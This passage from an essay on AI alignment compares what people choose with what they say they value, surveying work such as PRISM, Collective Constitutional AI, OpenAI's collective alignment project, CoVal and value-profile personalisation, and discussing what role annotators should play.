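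Contested values are also harder to infer from choices than attitudes to risk are. Two well-chosen lottery questions were enough to match the written instructions, but in PRISM, a person's ratings in several other conversations hardly improved predictions. A lottery affects only the person who chooses it, while an annotator's choice between two answers about abortion helps decide what other people will read. The lottery experiment is good evidence that people leave things out when they describe what they want, but it gives little reason to let their choices overrule what they say about a question like abortion.

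Supplying both kinds of evidence doesn't let a developer avoid the decision either. When the choices and the instructions led to different predictions, a Claude agent given both followed the instructions 67% of the time, while one based on GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. In effect, the developer of the underlying model had already decided how much each should count.

### Choosing something without wanting it

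Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, criticised Samuelson's method for inferring preferences from choices, because people sometimes choose out of duty or convention rather than liking. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) used the term "commitment" for acting on a principle even when doing so leaves one worse off. Economists can still describe a committed person as maximising something if the person's choices are consistent. But Sen objects in the same paper that calling someone rational then means only that their choices are consistent, and doesn't show what they were trying to achieve.

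Economists have replied to Sen that modern revealed preference theory makes no claim about what goes on in people's heads. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, accepts that this lets the theory partly escape Sen's objection, but argues that the objection still holds outside consumer choice and markets. The preference data used to train reward models falls well outside those settings.

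The objection applies to annotators in both directions. One person might enjoy a cruel joke but choose the kinder answer because they think a chatbot should be kind, so a reward model trained on choices may learn people's principles as well as their tastes. Another might choose the joke and regret it. The choices alone don't show which were made on principle.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the second kind of person. Its example is a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest would rather the host took the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

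In their model, a user scrolls through posts on a platform. After each post, there is a probability q that the user's thoughtful side still wants to continue. There is also a probability p that the post appeals to the user's impulsive side, which then moves on to the next post without thinking. Each post is worth v to the thoughtful side until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Time spent on a post costs W throughout. On average the user reads 1/(1 − q) posts that they want and p/(1 − p) that they don't, so the net value of a visit is

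(v − W) / (1 − q) − W · p / (1 − p).

The table shows what happens when v is 2 and W is 1.

| Version of the platform | Posts the user wants | Posts after that | Total posts read | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More worthwhile (q = 0.875, p = 0.5) | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| More compulsive (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More compulsive still (q = 0.8, p = 0.9) | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

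The second and third versions increase reading by the same amount, but one makes the visit better and the other makes it much worse. A platform that counts only posts read can't tell them apart, even if its only goal is its users' happiness. In the last version, a user who can foresee the result stays away. The model therefore shows how a platform's most active users can also be the ones who suddenly quit.

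The model fits ordinary preference data only loosely, because a paid annotator comparing two answers isn't scrolling compulsively. It fits better when a developer learns from how long users talk to a chatbot or how often they return. It also assumes that the thoughtful side's preferences are the real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they are taking this side's perspective, and many readers will agree with them about crisps. The assumption is less obviously right for someone who says that a chatbot should be strictly businesslike and is then comforted by a warm one. The statement could be the person's thoughtful preference or what they think a sensible adult should say.

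### What statements add

A statement can include a reason, which also applies to cases the person hasn't seen. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept because it ranks one option above another without giving a reason. They argue that people construct preferences from richer concepts such as honesty or health. A model that learns only the resulting preferences is unlikely to extend them to new situations in ways the person would endorse.

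They propose describing a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as possible, and then decides. The weighing may fail. For example, someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may be unable to rank the two, and may not consider them equal either.

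The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a person's inability to compare two options. If the person picks each option half the time, the model gives both the same score. It then predicts that if one option improves by one point, the person will choose it 73% of the time. But someone who can't weigh freedom against security may be just as torn after a small pay rise in the secure country. They could easily explain that they can't compare the two, but their choices would look random.

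Statements are also open to inspection. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles let the public understand and debate the values that go into a model, while crowdworkers' opaque choices do not. People can't endorse or reject the weight that choices give to a response's length, for example, unless they know about it.

The best reply is that stated principles are easy to endorse because they leave open what to do when they conflict. Nearly everyone in PRISM wanted answers that were helpful, factual and well written, but these priorities did little to predict which answers they liked. A principle constrains a model only once someone has decided how to resolve such conflicts, and people often work out their views on that by looking at cases.

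Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to stop treating preferences as the target. They propose that AI systems instead meet standards suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. Annotators could still compare responses, but they would judge which one a good assistant would give instead of which one they liked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say current practice confuses these two questions. Changing the question may not be enough, though, because rewording the question was the least reliable way to change people's choices in the driving-game experiments.

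### The annotator's role

Much of the disagreement comes from treating annotation as a single kind of task. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment to new cases, providing evidence, and holding authority to decide how a model should behave. Coyne focuses mainly on how developers select, instruct and check annotators, but the roles may also help in deciding what to do when someone's choices and statements conflict.

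| Role | Whom to recruit | If choices and statements conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Follow neither; ask what the designers' policy requires |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Follow whichever is more accurate |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Report both, and say which one the model will follow |
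| Authority | A random, representative group | Follow what the group decided knowingly |

Suppose annotators say that a chatbot should always warn users about drug interactions, but choose shorter answers without the warning. If the designers' policy requires the warning, the choices are errors. If the question is whether two drugs interact, a pharmacist's view counts for more than either the choices or the statements. If the aim is to learn what patients prefer, the choices are evidence, although patients might choose differently after reading about a case that went wrong. If the annotators have authority to set the rule, they should know that they are setting one. Otherwise, someone who chooses the shorter answer because it is easier to read could be wrongly counted as voting against warnings.

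In Coyne's examples, designers decide style, evidence about facts settles medication doses, evidence about what a community thinks settles what is offensive, and a group with authority decides politically controversial questions. The case for letting designers decide style rests partly on a company's right to decide how its product talks. That argument is reasonable for a choice between an excited and a neutral tone, but much less so for flattery, which looks like style but made people less willing to apologise after a quarrel.

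If a company chooses annotators for their agreement with its staff and overrules them when they differ, it can't then claim that the public decided. Coyne warns that this would appear to shift responsibility for harm away from the company while the company kept control. Paying a representative sample of people doesn't give them authority either, unless the company agrees to be bound by the result.

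Even if a developer runs a separate annotation process for each quality, as Coyne recommends, the results must eventually feed into one model. Someone must still have the authority to decide how much a warning should count against brevity.

### Principles that the public writes or ranks

One way to give statements more weight is to have the public write the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to propose guidelines for AI behaviour and vote on them. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them by hand as a constitution, and fine-tuned a model on it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that the resulting model did as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

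This keeps annotators' habits, such as favoring long answers, out of the process, because people vote on statements about values instead of choosing between answers. But the researchers interpret the public's statements when they rewrite them, and a language model interprets them again when it judges responses. When *C3AI* appeared, nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also points out that the process is a kind of majority rule, so a principle that most participants support governs everyone else too, a drawback the vote shares with pooling.

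OpenAI's collective alignment project worked in the opposite direction, from choices to principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their rankings. OpenAI generated three of the four responses to represent different opinions about the ideal answer, so participants chose from a wider range than usual. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by how well they fitted the Model Spec.

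People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, so the 80% agreement doesn't show that people agree with the text of the Model Spec. To find out how much the Spec contributed, OpenAI could have the same model rank the responses without it.

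Researchers and a reasoning model each proposed changes to the document based on the largest disagreements. In one case, a researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally and adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest, so in Coyne's terms it used participants' input as evidence while keeping the authority to decide.

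That was partly justified, because participants judged each answer by itself. Someone who preferred a more permissive answer about politics had no occasion to consider that the same rule might allow mass manipulation. But OpenAI never asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. The project therefore replaces the gap between people's choices and their values with one between their choices and someone else's summary of them.

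### Asking for reasons as well as choices

In the same study, participants also wrote down what a good answer to each prompt should do. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned this material into a public dataset. After ranking the responses to a prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts.

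These statements are much more specific than "be helpful". For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted evidence from real trials and no suggestion that poorer people are lazy. The statements also contradicted one another. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the average ratings favoured both avoiding religious commentary unless the user asked for it and including relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and it left out both of these. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

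To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people, about 70% of them from the original study, rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. They scored each response by the criteria it met. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking more often, in about 75% of comparisons, presumably because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals.

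So criteria for a particular prompt predict choices among new responses to it, unlike the general priorities in PRISM. But the scores combine everyone's criteria, so the test doesn't show whether people choose according to the criteria they wrote themselves. The original study collected rankings and criteria from the same people, so researchers could check this.

Grounded Constitutional AI combines reasons for particular choices with general statements of values. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) took the reasons from HelpSteer2, whose annotators explained their preferences, and the values from PRISM, whose participants described in their own words how an AI should behave. A language model rewrote both as short principles. The researchers grouped similar principles, had a language model summarise the most typical ones in each group, and then kept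 the best five from each source.

They scored a principle drawn from HelpSteer2 by how well it predicted annotators' choices:

score = correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9).

The 9 in the denominator lowers the scores of principles that seldom apply. A principle that is right in nine of ten relevant comparisons scores 0.47, while one that is right in 700 of 1,000 scores 0.69. Rules about rare dangers would therefore be unlikely to be selected this way, which is one reason to add general values separately. Bell and colleagues chose the general values by how closely the statements in a group agreed.

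An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, served as a comparison. It has a language model guess the principles from annotators' choices alone. At least six of its ten principles favor detail, elaboration or clear structure, and none mentions harm or bias. A developer using this method to find out what annotators value would mostly have learned their taste in formatting. The combined constitution also includes principles about avoiding false or harmful information, acting impartially and being kind.

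Of 51 people who compared the two constitutions, 41 preferred the combined one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and showed no clear preference between the two sets overall. The difference may come from what each list covers as a whole. Someone rating a principle about clear structure on its own may approve of it without noticing that the list doesn't mention safety.

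The researchers also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on each constitution and gave both versions 100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They coded the responses themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of those from the model trained on the combined constitution, compared with 37% for the other. The models did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and social bias.

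These results show the benefit of adding general values, but not how much annotators' reasons contributed, because the comparison changed both at once. Bell and colleagues treat the reasons as the true basis of the choices. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and the annotator prefers the longer of two replies, explaining that it has a more considerate tone. That may be the real reason, but the annotator could also have liked the longer reply and then found a respectable explanation. In PRISM, the reasons people gave had almost no connection with any measured difference in the text.

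The method also doesn't settle which kind of evidence should take priority. The people who supplied the general values weren't the people who made the choices, so the method couldn't use anyone's statements to correct that person's own choices. During training, an AI judge compared each pair of responses using one principle picked at random, so each principle applied to about a tenth of the comparisons. The researchers, rather than the people they consulted, set the even split between general values and reasons. Bell and colleagues describe the result as a candidate that the people affected should discuss and ratify.

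### Starting from a measured value profile

Psychologists have tested questionnaires that measure how people rank broad values, and a developer could use the answers directly. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used a questionnaire with 57 questions about 19 values, such as care, security, achievement and power. They chose 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and tested whether a model could give advice that fitted each one.

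The method uses only the part of a person's profile that is relevant to each question. A language model first rates each value's relevance to the request as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program multiplies this rating by the person's score for the value, which measures how much they care about it compared with their own average, and selects the two values with the highest products. Suppose someone who scores 0.8 on care, 0.5 on security and −0.6 on achievement asks whether to leave a safe job for a more ambitious one. If care has a relevance of 0.5 and the other two have 1, the products are 0.4, 0.5 and −0.6. The model then emphasises security and care, and plays down achievement.

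The researchers created 1,501 situations in which values conflict, and used some of them to test several methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed each value. The table shows the average correlation between the person's ranking of the relevant values and the ranking in the advice. It also shows how well the advice was reasoned.

| What the model used | Match with the person's values | Quality of reasoning (1–5) |
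|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| The selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The selected values, plus training on each value | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographics were almost useless here too. Choosing the relevant values worked better than supplying the whole profile. Extra training improved the match further but reduced quality somewhat, though the loss was smaller in human ratings than in the AI judge's. The match was poorest for people who cared most about power, status or achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the model's cautious and considerate defaults.

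The improvements may be larger when an AI judge scores the advice than when people do. In a check with 51 people, the selected values scored 4.62 out of 6 in the advice written to emphasise them and 4.44 in ordinary advice. That check didn't include the version with extra training.

A more basic problem is that a close match may not be what people want. Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately measured whether the advice expressed a person's values, not whether the person liked it, because liking also depends on other qualities. That is a sensible measure, but it doesn't test the gap between stated values and choices. Someone who values security may ask for advice because they worry that they are too cautious. PRISM participants also disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values at all. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method avoids pooling by giving each person their own answer, but it relies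 on a language model to determine which of their values a situation involves. The researchers also warn that advice tailored to someone's values could be used to manipulate them.

### Asking people about what their choices taught

Most of these methods do not ask people whether they accept the result. A developer could add that step to ordinary training. After fitting a reward model, the developer would identify what it rewards and tell the annotators, for example, that their choices had trained it to favour longer answers even when the extra text added nothing. The annotators would then say whether they wanted a model to do that.

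If the people who made the choices endorsed the preference, their choices and statements would agree. If nearly all of them rejected it, the developer would have a much better reason to correct the labels than its own dislike of what people had chosen. If they were split, the developer would have to either keep the disagreement in the reward model or give someone the authority to resolve it.

People might say they dislike flattery or padding only because that is the respectable answer, so the developer should also show them new pairs of answers that differ in little besides that feature, and tell them so. Someone who knows that two answers contain the same information and still picks the longer one probably likes length for its own sake. If they switch to the shorter one, their earlier choices were a poor guide to what they wanted.
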